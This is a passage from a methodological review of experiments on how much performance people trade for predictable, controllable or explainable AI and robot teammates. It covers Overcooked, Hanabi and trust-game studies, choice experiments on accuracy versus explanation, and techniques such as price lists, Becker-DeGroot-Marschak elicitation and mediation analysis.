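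Most of the 55 people in the main study preferred the steady partner. Morishita and colleagues then added data from a pilot, for 74 people in all, and estimated the separate effects of each partner's performance and predictability. Both coefficients were positive, at 0.76 for performance (standard error 0.17) and 0.39 for predictability (standard error 0.16).

This is a hint that predictability attracts people even after accounting for performance, but the analysis was not planned in advance, and the partners' performance and predictability were closely linked by design. Observers who preferred the steady partner also tended to copy its actions, which works best when the partner is consistent. The 0.39 may therefore partly reflect how useful predictability was for copying.

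### Choosing a partner in the kitchen

The cooking game avoids the conflict in Coins because the person and their partner earn the same reward for each dish. In an earlier experiment with 59 people, McDonald and Gonzalez found that participants said they preferred a new type of AI partner to a standard one on the four kitchen layouts where teams scored higher with it, but not on the fifth.

Their second experiment tested what else people care about. Each of 116 people played on two of the five layouts, and the researchers paid a bonus for every dish. All the partners used the same trained policy, with settings that could encourage or discourage two jobs, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot, or leave them neutral. On each layout, people played three rounds with each of these partners:

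- the controllable partner, whose settings the person chose before each round;
- the fixed partner, whose settings were random but stayed on the screen;
- the hidden partner, whose settings were random and didn't appear.

In the tenth and last round on that layout, people played with the partner they chose. McDonald and Gonzalez modelled these choices, controlling for the layout, the settings and the person's scores with each partner. The model predicted that people would choose the controllable partner more than half the time on every layout.

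This is a revealed preference, but it doesn't show that people gave up any dishes. Someone who liked how the fixed partner worked could give the controllable one the same settings and get the same behaviour. Choosing the controllable partner therefore didn't in itself lower the score, though people could lower or raise it through the settings they chose.

Predictability also doesn't explain why people would choose the controllable partner over the fixed one. After adjusting for score and for how closely the partner seemed to follow its settings, people rated the two almost equally predictable, with a difference of only 0.01 on the 21-step scale. They still rated the controllable partner 0.94 steps higher for effectiveness and 0.83 higher for enjoyment, so they may simply have liked being in control.

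The fixed and hidden partners are the ones to compare for predictability, because they differed only in the display. The experiment wasn't well suited to this comparison. With two layouts each, 116 people could make at most 232 final choices. If most of those went to the controllable partner, fewer than 116 choices were left to compare the other two, spread over five layouts and many combinations of settings. A researcher interested in predictability could leave out the controllable partner and have everyone choose between the fixed and hidden ones.

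Controlling for score in a statistical model also differs from telling people that the scores are equal. The model estimates which partner people with similar scores chose. A participant who did equally well with two partners might still have expected to do better with one of them in the tenth round, for instance because they had just worked out how to use the controls.

### Choosing settings that narrow the partner's behaviour

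McDonald and Gonzalez also looked at the settings people chose in the final round. They expected people who wanted a predictable partner to encourage one job and discourage the other. People who cared only about dishes should instead have chosen the settings that scored highest on average.

On three of the five layouts, people favoured encouraging one job and discouraging the other, although different settings scored as well or better. The other two layouts gave less support. On one, people split between encouraging onions while discouraging deliveries and encouraging both jobs, and both combinations scored below the best. On the other, the kitchen's design forced the AI partner to do every job, and the great majority of people encouraged both.

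McDonald and Gonzalez describe this as "some indication" that people value predictability over results. It is the closest the experiment comes to showing that people give up performance for predictability, but it falls short for several reasons.

Most importantly, people probably didn't know what they were giving up. The researchers averaged scores across many participants' rounds, and no participant saw those averages. On each layout, a participant had tried at most three of the nine possible combinations of settings with the controllable partner and seen one more with the fixed partner, so they had experienced at most four with the settings visible. They may have chosen the best combination they knew.

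They may also have expected a clear division of labour to score higher. A player who sets the partner to handle onions can concentrate on deliveries, and might reasonably expect the two to get in each other's way less. If that belief was wrong, the team lost dishes by mistake. Where the other settings scored no better, the team lost nothing.

The narrower settings may not have made the partner more predictable either. They reduced the variety of its behaviour, but as with the Hanabi partners, less variety isn't the same as more predictability. For example, a partner that puts onions in the pot until it is full and then delivers the soup does both jobs, yet anyone who can see the pot knows what it will do next. McDonald and Gonzalez didn't ask people to predict the partner's next job under each combination of settings.

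A small change to the design would make the test much stronger. The researchers could run the nine combinations with a separate group, then show each new participant the average number of dishes for each combination. If people still chose a narrower combination that scored lower, and could predict the partner's behaviour better with it, they would be knowingly giving up dishes, although their reason might be to keep a job they enjoyed for themselves.

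### Choosing between people and language models

More recent partner-choice experiments use language models, which people can talk to before choosing a partner. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 975 people in total. In each round, a person called the selector had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Before deciding, the selector could send both candidates a question and read their answers. If the selector gave the points away, they became 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back.

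In the main conditions, half the candidates were people and half were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants received a bonus based on three randomly chosen rounds. This design has two advantages over Coins. Everyone knew that going without a partner was worth exactly 10 points, and each selector made many choices instead of one. Selectors never met the same pair of candidates twice, so they were learning about types of partner, not individuals.

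In the first experiment, bots returned an average of 19.1 points and people 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less, and a statistical model could predict returns from messages much better for bots than for people. Even so, selectors who couldn't see which candidates were bots chose bots in only 41% of rounds and people in 45%.

Selectors lost almost 8 points a round by playing with a person, but most of that loss came from mistaken beliefs about how much each candidate would return. When Jiang and colleagues asked about those beliefs, selectors expected an average of 13.7 points from the bots and 12.8 from the people, a difference of less than 1 point. They had been attributing the bots' generosity to people and people's lack of it to bots. Without this data on expectations, a researcher might conclude that selectors were knowingly sacrificing almost 8 points a round to play with a person.

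The second experiment labelled the bots for some of the groups. In the first two rounds, selectors in those groups chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, although they didn't expect the bots to return less. Their average estimate was 13.7 points for bots and 12.1 for people, a difference that could be due to chance. They therefore seem to have preferred human partners even after accounting for what they expected to earn. In the second half of the game, after they had learned more about both types, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. The third experiment, with 18 rounds instead of 10, found the same reversal.

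These results don't show how much people valued the bots' predictability, because the more predictable bots also returned more. Measuring that would require two sets of bots with the same average return. One set might always return 12 points and the other anything from 4 to 20. Even then, some people would choose the first set because they dislike uncertain earnings, not because they like to know what a partner will do.

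Another experiment shows how far a stated preference can differ from what people do when money is at stake. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a bonus for the value they gained. Each person played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An Advisor suggested a move that the person could change, a Coach commented on the person's draft move, and a Delegate made the move itself. On every turn, people could use the help or act alone.

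When the researchers asked afterwards which form of help people would want if they played again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no help. The Advisor's lead over the Delegate was much smaller in the paid games, where 72% of people used the Advisor to make at least one offer and 65% used the Delegate. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because each game offered only one form of help and nobody had to choose between the Advisor and the Delegate with money at stake. A fourth paid game with a free choice of help would have measured that preference directly.

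Zhu and colleagues describe a mismatch between preference and performance, since groups did best with access to the Delegate. Those groups achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than earlier groups without AI, who had achieved 54%, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played, so people who asked for the Advisor didn't know that they might be giving anything up. Choosing the Advisor mainly gave them more control, because they could overrule the AI.

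### Judging a partner-choice study

A choice with real consequences is better evidence than a questionnaire answer, but it still has to meet the other conditions for measuring a trade. The table applies three of them.

| Study | Were the stakes real? | Did people know the expected scores? | Were the options matched apart from predictability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues, third study | Yes, at 2 cents a point | No, they saw no totals and had barely played alone | No, the agents differed in motives and skill |
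| Morishita and colleagues | The choice decided whom they watched next | Partly, from watching each partner | No, the noisy partner also earned less |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, choice of partner | Yes, with a bonus for each dish | Partly, from three rounds with each | Only the fixed and hidden partners were |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, choice of settings | Yes, with a bonus for each dish | Mostly not | No, the settings also changed who did which job |
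| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, in three random rounds | Often not, but the researchers recorded their estimates | No, the bots also returned more |
| Zhu and colleagues, final question | No | No | No, the forms of help differed in control |

Readers can check whether the stakes were large enough to matter by multiplying the difference in average score by the payment per point. If the result is a few cents, people who chose the lower-scoring partner may simply not have cared about the money.

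The best way to check whether people knew the scores is to ask them for estimates, as Jiang and colleagues did in every round. A study that lets people learn about each partner only through experience should report how many rounds they had and how much the scores varied, because the worse partner can easily be ahead by luck after three rounds.

Matching the options is the hardest part, since most ways of making a partner less predictable also change how well it plays. One solution is to use the same partner twice and change only what the person can foresee, as in the comparison of the fixed and hidden kitchen partners. The researcher can then create the performance gap through participants' pay, for example by deducting one dish from the total whenever they choose the partner with the display. If a pilot has measured how many extra dishes the display helps teams make, and participants know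 both that number and the deduction, then those who choose the display when the deduction is larger have knowingly given up dishes for it.

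## Working out how much performance people would give up

A single choice gives only a bound on a worker's residual preference, r. If a worker knowingly gives up five parts an hour to work with the predictable partner, r must be worth more than five parts, but the choice doesn't show how much more. If the worker picks the efficient partner instead, r is worth less than five parts and may be worth nothing. A worker who would give up five parts but not eight has an r between five and eight parts.

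The same is true of groups. If 80% of participants give up five parts, the median r is above five, but recruiting more people wouldn't show how many would give up eight. To measure how much performance people would give up, a researcher has to offer the choice at several performance gaps.

### Finding the indifference point

Let ΔS be the team score people expect with the predictable partner minus the score they expect with its rival. It is negative when choosing the predictable partner costs points. If p is the probability of choosing the predictable partner, the logit model is

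log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + βΔS.

The left side is the log-odds of choosing the predictable partner. α is the log-odds when the two scores are equal, and β is how much the log-odds change with each point of difference between the scores. People are indifferent when p = 0.5, where the log-odds are zero and ΔS = −α ÷ β.

Here is an invented example with four gaps:

| ΔS (points) | Share choosing the predictable partner | Log-odds |
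|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| −5 | 67% | 0.69 |
| −10 | 50% | 0 |
| −15 | 33% | −0.69 |

The log-odds start at 1.39 and fall by about 0.69 for every 5 points, so α = 1.39 and β = 0.139. The indifference point is −1.39 ÷ 0.139 = −10, which means the median participant would give up 10 points a game for the predictable partner.

The gaps should extend to both sides of the indifference point. With 100 different people at each of these four gaps, the 95% confidence interval for the sacrifice would run from about 8.4 to 11.6 points. If the same 400 people had faced only gaps of 0 and 5 points, the interval would run from about 5 to 15 points, because the researcher would have to extend the line beyond the gaps tested.

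The curve has two possible explanations. People may differ, with some willing to give up 2 points and others 18, or everyone may value the predictable partner at about 10 points but choose somewhat erratically. The indifference point is the same either way. But the model also predicts that 20% of people would choose the predictable partner at a gap of 20 points, and those people value it that highly only if the first explanation is right. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by having the same people choose repeatedly.

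ΔS has to be the score difference people expect. If a researcher uses the scores from a few practice rounds instead, luck will make some differences look larger or smaller than people believed. Choices then seem to depend less on score than they do, which shrinks the estimate of β. If that estimate fell by half in the example while α stayed the same, the estimated sacrifice would double to 20 points, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

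Calculating an exchange rate also requires a measure of predictability. Suppose that when the researcher pauses the game, participants correctly predict 85% of the predictable partner's next moves and 55% of the other partner's. They would then be giving up 10 points for 30 percentage points of prediction accuracy, or about a third of a point per percentage point. This rate is an average, and participants may value an increase from 55% to 70% much more than one from 70% to 85%. Only a study with a third partner could test this.

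### Three ways to offer several gaps

A price list shows all the gaps on one page. Suppose teams average 100 points with the efficient partner. Each row offers a choice between that partner and the predictable one, whose team is expected to score 100 in the first row, 96 in the second, then 92, 88 and so on. Someone who picks the predictable partner down to 92 and the efficient one from 88 would give up 8 points but not 12. The researcher then draws one row at random, and the person plays the next paid round with the partner they picked in that row. People have no reason to answer dishonestly, because any row could be drawn and an answer in one row doesn't change what the others offer.

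People may switch near the middle of a price list because that looks like the normal place to switch, so different participants should see lists with different ranges. Some people also switch back and forth, which may mean they didn't understand the task.

With adaptive gaps, each question depends on the previous answer. If r is probably between 0 and 16 points, the researcher first asks about a loss of 8. A person who accepts it is asked about 12, and if they refuse that, about 10. Three questions narrow the range to 2 points, while a price list would need seven rows. However, one careless answer at the start confines the remaining questions to the wrong half of the range. People may also realise that if they refuse the predictable partner, the next question will offer it at a smaller loss. A researcher can remove this incentive by drawing the gap that counts before the questions begin,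 then assigning the partner that the person's answers imply they would choose at that gap.

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, proposed in 1964, researchers directly ask each person for the most points they would give up to work with the predictable partner. The researchers then draw a number at random. If it is no higher than the person's stated maximum, the person works with the predictable partner and loses that many points. Otherwise, they work with the efficient partner and lose nothing.

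People do best by stating their true value. Suppose the predictable partner is worth 10 points to someone. If they say 14 and the price is 12, they pay 12 points for something worth 10. If they say 6 and the price is 8, they miss a chance to get it for less than it is worth to them. The stated figure affects whether they pay but not how much, so they can't get a better price by bargaining. Many people find this hard to believe, so it helps to let them practise first with a token that the researcher will buy back for a fixed number of points.

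The procedure gives a figure for each person, so it shows how much people differ without a model. Bartling, Fehr and Herz similarly asked each principal for the lowest effort at which she would delegate.

All three methods need score gaps between the partners that are real and known. Researchers can create a gap without changing how either partner behaves by deducting points for choosing the predictable one, as with the kitchen display. If teams score 3 points more with the predictable partner and the deduction is 8, choosing that partner leaves them 5 points worse off. The offer should probably show the totals after the deduction, since people may resent a penalty more than an equally large difference in score.

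### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

None of the robot, Hanabi, Coins or Overcooked experiments used these methods to measure the value of predictability. In the closest research, people choose between an AI system's accuracy and their ability to understand its decisions. That choice has the same form as trading performance for predictability, although someone can understand the reasons for one decision without being able to predict the next.

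Much of this research uses choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features. As *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains, the method assumes that people pick the option they value most, so a researcher can infer the relative weight of each feature from their choices. Dividing the weight of an explanation by the weight of one percentage point of accuracy would give the number of percentage points people would give up for an explanation. The calculation works only if the options state accuracy in numbers.

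In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) gave each of 1,027 Danish adults 12 choices between three medical AI systems and "none of these". They described the systems without using numbers. Whether a physician remained responsible for the decision mattered most, accounting for 46.8% of the total weight people gave to the features. Whether the system's decision came with an explanation accounted for 27.3%, and performance for only 6.6%.

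The fourfold difference between the weight patients gave to explanations and to performance probably depends on the performance levels tested. The worst system performed as well as a physician, and the other two levels were "somewhat better" and "significantly better". Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. In their model, moving from the lowest to the highest level of performance adds 0.59 to a system's appeal, while moving from no explanation to one as good as a physician's adds 1.94. On average, an explanation was therefore worth more than the whole difference between "equally good" and "significantly better". This gives only a minimum for how much performance patients would give up for an explanation, and because the levels were described in words, that minimum has no units.

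Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the survey for 596 people in Singapore, but their version has the same limitation because it kept the three verbal levels of performance. Explanation had a weight of 27.7% and performance about 9%. The similar results suggest that the Danish finding wasn't a fluke, but they don't show how people would react to a system that makes more mistakes than a doctor.

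One study that did include such a system found the opposite in healthcare. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England, in which 36 people heard from experts and deliberated for five days. The jurors voted on three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, one was as accurate as the expert and partly explained them, and one was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The most accurate system received 86% of votes for diagnosing strokes and 92% for matching kidneys to patients, but only 25% for recruitment and 22% for criminal justice.

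Each vote puts a bound on how much accuracy the voter would give up for an explanation. The 42% who chose the least accurate system for criminal justice valued its full explanation more than the accuracy they gave up, and those who chose the most accurate system valued an explanation less than that accuracy. The large differences between the four settings also suggest that people don't trade accuracy for explanation at a single rate. However, the witnesses differed too, since they included people affected by such decisions in the healthcare scenarios and were people who would use the systems in the other two.

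Many jurors wanted explanations for practical reasons, such as helping a rejected candidate do better next time. A study of teammates would need to separate out any instrumental value of this kind, because a person who expects a predictable partner to help them improve may be hoping for a higher score later.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, used a slider to measure which of the two qualities people preferred. One end represented a "completely accurate" AI that people couldn't understand at all, and the other a completely understandable AI that was "not at all accurate". Zero marked indifference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. The answers varied so much that both averages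 were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from zero. These averages show a preference for accuracy, but they can't be converted into a number of errors.

The same research gives a good reason not to ask people how important predictability is to them. When Nussberger and colleagues asked only how important it was to understand an AI, people rated understanding as more important for high-stakes decisions. But when understanding the AI meant losing accuracy, people were more willing to sacrifice understanding for these decisions. High stakes make both understanding and accuracy matter more, and the importance rating measured only understanding.

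### A choice experiment with numbers

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, came closest to measuring an exchange rate. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between two hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied five other features independently of this. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability that people chose a system by 0.285, or about 0.014 for each percentage point. Dividing the other effects by this figure gives a rough conversion, which Wang and colleagues don't make themselves:

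| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in probability of being chosen | Equivalent cut in wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | 0.272 | 19 percentage points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 0.156 | 11 percentage points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 0.129 | 9 percentage points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 0.128 | 9 percentage points |
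| Independent auditors check for bias | 0.068 | 5 percentage points |

By this arithmetic, people would choose a system that explains its decisions and wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants about as often as one that explains nothing and wrongly rejects 10%. This conversion is more believable than most because the experiment tested error rates across the whole range, and the probability of choosing a system fell by nearly the same amount when the error rate rose from 10% to 20% as when it rose from 20% to 30%.

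Even so, Wang and colleagues warn that comparing the effects doesn't show how much of one thing a person would give up to get more of another (the marginal rate of substitution). Each effect is an average that mixes how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it. A minority who insist on explanations could raise the average a lot, so 9 percentage points may not be what the typical applicant would accept. The choices were also hypothetical.

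Their experiment tested whether applicants wanted a human review only to correct mistakes. If so, a review should have mattered more when the system made more mistakes. But the effect of a review changed by just 0.001 between error rates of 10% and 30%. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, well inside the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance for a negligible change. This counts against a purely instrumental motive, though applicants may also have doubted that reviews would work well at a company with a system that made so many mistakes.

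A study of teammates could use this test by varying how much a wrong guess about a partner's next move hurts performance. An instrumental preference for the predictable partner should grow as wrong guesses do more harm, while a residual preference should remain even when they do none.

### Money people give up to keep control

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured how much of their expected winnings people actually gave up to keep control. Participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's answer to a different one, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. If the prize is $10 and a participant thinks they have a 60% chance of being right and their partner has a 70% chance, betting on themselves gives up $1 of an expected $7, or 14%. Because these estimates differ from one decision to the next, the experiment covers many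 performance gaps without the researchers having to create them.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions. Given their own estimates, they would have done so in 56.4% if they had cared only about money. Owens and colleagues calculate that the average participant would sacrifice 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

Asking for the estimates made a large difference to the result. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, participants chose to control their own payoff 20% more often than people would if they wanted only money and had accurate beliefs. Only 34% of that excess had to come from a wish for control, and overconfidence explained some of the rest. Without the estimates, a researcher might have attributed the whole excess to the wish for control, making it look about three times as important.

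Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, also found that people gave up money to make their own decisions, whether they stood to gain or lose, and that overconfidence couldn't explain this. Participants seemed to know they were earning less than they could have.

Together with the 16.7% premium that Bartling, Fehr and Herz found, these studies show that people will pay a noticeable share of their earnings for something other than the result. But we can't assume that people would give up 8% to 17% of a team's score for a predictable partner, because they would still depend on that partner, unlike someone who bets on their own answer. In the Overcooked experiment, people enjoyed controlling their partner's settings more than just seeing them, even though they found the partner about equally predictable either way.

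The method can be reused in other studies more readily than the number it produced. Before each choice, participants could estimate the team's score with each partner, and the researcher could enter the difference between the two estimates into the logit model as ΔS. A small bonus for accurate estimates would discourage people from adjusting them to justify the partner they already liked.

### Why published coefficients don't convert into points

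Some studies that weren't designed to measure how much performance people would give up still report enough data to attempt an estimate. McDonald and Gonzalez modelled people's ratings of how enjoyable each partner was in Overcooked, on a 21-step scale. Being able to control the partner's settings added 1.39 steps compared with having them hidden, while seeing fixed settings added 0.18. Each extra dish added 1.23 steps.

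Dividing these figures, which McDonald and Gonzalez don't do, makes control worth 1.39 ÷ 1.23 = 1.1 dishes in rated enjoyment, and displaying the fixed settings worth 0.18 ÷ 1.23 = 0.15 dishes. The second figure is more relevant to predictability because the fixed and hidden partners behaved in the same way. But the display's effect on enjoyment wasn't significant, and its standard error implies a range of about −0.2 to 0.5 dishes.

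These comparisons of ratings don't show how many dishes anyone would give up. People enjoy a round more when it goes well, so the score coefficient partly reflects the pleasure of having just succeeded. Someone could enjoy a controllable partner as much as 1.1 extra dishes and still choose the dishes when each one earns a bonus.

Comparing the controllable partner with the fixed one in the same model gives (1.39 − 0.18) ÷ 1.23 = 0.98 dishes. The result also depends on what else is in the model. McDonald and Gonzalez fitted another that accounts for how closely the partner seemed to follow its settings. In that model, control adds 0.83 steps and each dish adds 0.63, so control is worth 1.3 dishes.

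In Hanabi, the same arithmetic can give an impossible answer. Siu and colleagues measured how often each agent made the plainly bad move of discarding a card that its information showed was safe to play, and related this to people's teamwork ratings, which could reach 35 points. Excluding the agent that moves at random, each additional percentage point of these discards was associated with a rating 9.03 points lower, and each additional game point with a rating 0.204 points higher. One more percentage point of discards would therefore be as bad as losing 9.03 ÷ 0.204 = 44 game points, although the maximum score is 25. With the random agent included, the figures are 2.54 and 0.365, and the answer drops to 7 game points.

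The result is absurd partly because the data cover such a narrow range. Among the seven agents that didn't play at random, bad discards made up between 0% and 0.5% of moves, so an increase of one percentage point is twice the largest difference between any two of them. The random agent made such discards 4.1% of the time, and including it gives a much flatter line. But that line mostly reflects the difference between one terrible partner and seven reasonable ones.

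The two slopes also come from separate regressions, each with a single predictor. HolmesBot, which made the most bad discards of the seven agents, also had the lowest average score when playing with a copy of itself. If people disliked it for several reasons, the slope for discards includes the effects of all of them. Siu and colleagues write that more bad discards cause the lower ratings, but with so few agents, the data can't separate the effect of discards from everything else that made an agent unpopular.

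Luck makes this worse, because the score in a few games of Hanabi depends heavily on the cards. That flattens the slope for score, just as luck shrank β in the invented example. The researchers measured discards over many games between AI agents, so that figure is much steadier. Dividing the slope for discards by the flattened slope for score therefore exaggerates how many points the bad discards are worth.

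The target game in *Human–AI collaboration* avoids two of these problems, since its model predicts choices instead of ratings and includes several features at once. But the constant in that model measures a preference for the agent people met first, so dividing it by the weight for score would estimate how much score people would give up to play with that agent. The weights for score are also too uncertain to divide by. With few targets, the weight for the AI agent's score was 0.325, with a 95% credible interval from −0.196 to 1.221. The weight for how often the agent took targets the person was after was −0.745. Dividing this second weight by the weight for score gives a ratio with a size of 2.3 at the central estimate for score and 0.6 at the top of its interval. As the weight for score approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and below zero it changes sign.

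In the Coins game, McKee and colleagues related both warmth and score to a choice with money at stake. Each extra step of rated warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by 2.10, and each extra point of score multiplied them by 1.06. Dividing log 2.10 by log 1.06 gives a value of about 13 points for a step of warmth, or 25 cents at 2 cents a point. This amount is at least plausible, but the two odds ratios again come from separate models. An agent that seemed warm was also probably going to leave the person more coins in the next round, so some of the 25 cents may be money that people expected to earn back.

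### What each study measures

The table sorts the main studies by whether they give a size, a bound or a direction. A size is an estimate of how much performance people would give up for predictability, a bound is a limit on that amount, and a direction shows only which option people favoured.

| Study | Performance gap | Preference | What the result gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues, in person | Teams succeeded more often with the predictable robot | 12 of 14 people preferred the predictable robot | Direction, with nothing given up |
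| Sagheb and colleagues, block stacking | Teams earned more with the opaque robot | No clear preference | No clear direction |
| Liu and colleagues, physical arm | Reaches took 12% longer with the legible arm | Higher ratings for the legible arm | Direction |
| First Hanabi study, 29 people | No significant difference in score | People preferred the rule-based agent | Direction |
| Siu and colleagues, 241 people | Scores varied across eight agents | Ratings followed the score only loosely | Direction |
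| *Human–AI collaboration*, few targets | Teams scored slightly more with the Ignorant agent | 82% picked the Omit agent over it | At best a small lower bound, and not for predictability |
| McKee and colleagues, third study | Participants didn't know the expected scores | People chose agents they found warm | Direction, for warmth |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, fixed and hidden partners | The model controlled for score | No significant difference in enjoyment | No clear direction |
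| McDonald and Gonzalez, choice of settings | Participants mostly didn't know the expected scores | Narrower settings were popular on three of five layouts | Direction |
| Ploug and colleagues | From "equally good" to "significantly better" than a physician | An explanation outweighed the whole range | Lower bound without units, for explanations |
| van der Veer and colleagues | From worse than a human expert to better | Most chose accuracy in healthcare, but not elsewhere | Bounds that vary by setting, for explanations |
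| Nussberger and colleagues | A slider without units | A slight lean towards accuracy | Direction |
| Wang and colleagues | 10% to 30% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | An explanation was worth about 9 percentage points | Rough size from hypothetical choices, for explanations |
| Owens and colleagues | The difference between two estimated chances of winning | People gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings | Size, for control |
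| Bartling, Fehr and Herz | Two lotteries with known odds and payoffs | People demanded a premium of 16.7% | Size, for control |

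## Separating predictability from trust, workload and other causes

Suppose a price list shows that people would give up 10 points a game to work with the predictable partner. They may also trust that partner more and find it less tiring to work with. Before attributing the 10 points to predictability, a researcher has to find out what caused the higher trust and lower workload.

Predictability may itself increase trust and reduce workload. Someone who can foresee a partner's moves doesn't need to watch it so closely, and may come to trust it. Trust and lower workload are then mediators, the routes by which predictability makes the partner attractive. But predictable and unpredictable partners may also differ in other ways. People may trust the predictable robot because it speaks more kindly, or have less to do because it carries the heavier parts. Trust and workload are then confounders,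 separate causes of people's preference that happen to vary with predictability.

A researcher should remove causes that are separate from predictability, preferably by building partners that don't differ in them. But removing a route through which predictability affects people's choices removes part of the effect under study. Similarly, a study of exercise that compared only people with the same blood pressure would miss any benefit that comes from lowering blood pressure.

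Some questions do require leaving out a route. The residual preference, r, leaves out the route through the team score. It still includes the effect of lower workload, since people may want to avoid the effort of watching a partner even if the score is the same. Trust is harder to classify because the belief that a partner will help the team score is part of the expected scores, P and E, while feeling at ease with the partner is part of r.

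In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) showed 322 people picture stories about a robot heading for its charging station, and varied how predictable, legible and well explained its behaviour was. Greater predictability raised people's trust in the robot's performance and their acceptance of it, but had no significant effect on their trust in its morals. If the same is true of teammates, telling people what score to expect with each partner should remove much of the effect that predictability has through trust.

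### Splitting an effect into its routes

Imagine that each participant names the most points they would give up to work with a certain robot instead of a standard one. The researcher decides at random whether that robot is predictable. On average, people offer 1.0 point more when it is, and this total has three parts:

- Predictability raises trust by 0.5 steps on a rating scale, and each step of trust adds 0.8 points to the offer, so 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points come through trust.
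- Predictability changes workload by −0.5 steps, and each extra step of workload changes the offer by −0.4 points, so −0.5 × −0.4 = 0.2 points come through lower workload.
- The other 0.4 points are a direct effect, meaning that they come from anything else about predictability, such as a dislike of being surprised.

Adding trust and workload to a regression amounts to comparing people who report the same levels of both. The estimated effect of predictability is then 0.4 points. That estimate is correct for this comparison, but reporting it as the full value of predictability would understate that value by 60%.

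Even the split into routes can easily be wrong. The total of 1.0 is sound because the researcher assigned the robots at random, but she did not assign people's levels of trust. *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (2011) explains that, even in a randomised experiment, the standard regression method fails if something unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. The table shows what the researcher would find in the example if the true split stayed the same but the measurement of trust went wrong.

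| What goes wrong | Apparent trust route | Workload route | Apparent direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| People rate their trust after making the offer | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Something unmeasured raises both trust and offers | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The trust ratings contain a lot of random error | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the second row, people who have just offered a lot for a robot rate it as more trustworthy to justify the offer. They offer more for the predictable robot, so the gap in rated trust grows from 0.5 to 0.75 steps. (The 0.8 would probably change too, but the example keeps it fixed for simplicity.)

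In the third row, the unmeasured cause might be luck. Someone whose practice rounds happened to go well trusts the robot more and also offers more for it, which makes each step of trust seem worth 1.2 points. If luck raised that figure to 1.6, the direct effect would seem to be zero, and the researcher would conclude that people want predictable robots only because they trust these robots more and find them less work.

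Better statistics can't fully fix this. *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* (Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers can't find the right model by reversing its arrows or comparing how well different versions fit the data. So a good fit wouldn't prove that trust led to the offer rather than the reverse.

The routes can also affect each other. Suppose a predictable partner lowers workload, and people with less to do both trust their partner more and trade more performance for it. Predictability, the treatment, then changes workload, which is a common cause of trust (the mediator) and the trade (the outcome). *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) recounts Pearl's 2001 observation that the usual kind of indirect effect can't be identified in this situation. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*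 (2025) describes another kind of effect that can isolate one mediator among several, but only if there are no unmeasured common causes.

### Agents that miss in a predictable direction

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) measured how predictability changes trust and workload. Thirty people played a game in which they defended cities against falling missiles with an agent's help. The agent moved the crosshair, but the person could take over at any time, and only the person could fire. Predictable agents always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while unpredictable agents missed at random.

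The researchers made a good and a poor version of each agent. In simulations without people, the good versions hit about 70% of missiles and the poor ones about 30%, with no significant difference between the predictable and unpredictable agents at either level. Each participant played three 90-second rounds with each agent. Participants rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11 after each round and completed a workload questionnaire after the third.

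| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Time the person controlled the aim | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and predictable | 82% | 5.3 s | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Good and unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 s | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Poor and predictable | 60% | 24.2 s | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Poor and unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 s | 15.5 | 2.2 |

With the good agents, predictability improved all four measures. With the poor agents, it lowered workload a little and left trust unchanged, perhaps because people, who destroyed 64% of the missiles when they played alone, had no use for an agent that bad. Predictability can therefore reduce workload without building trust, and the size of its effect through trust depends on how good the partner is.

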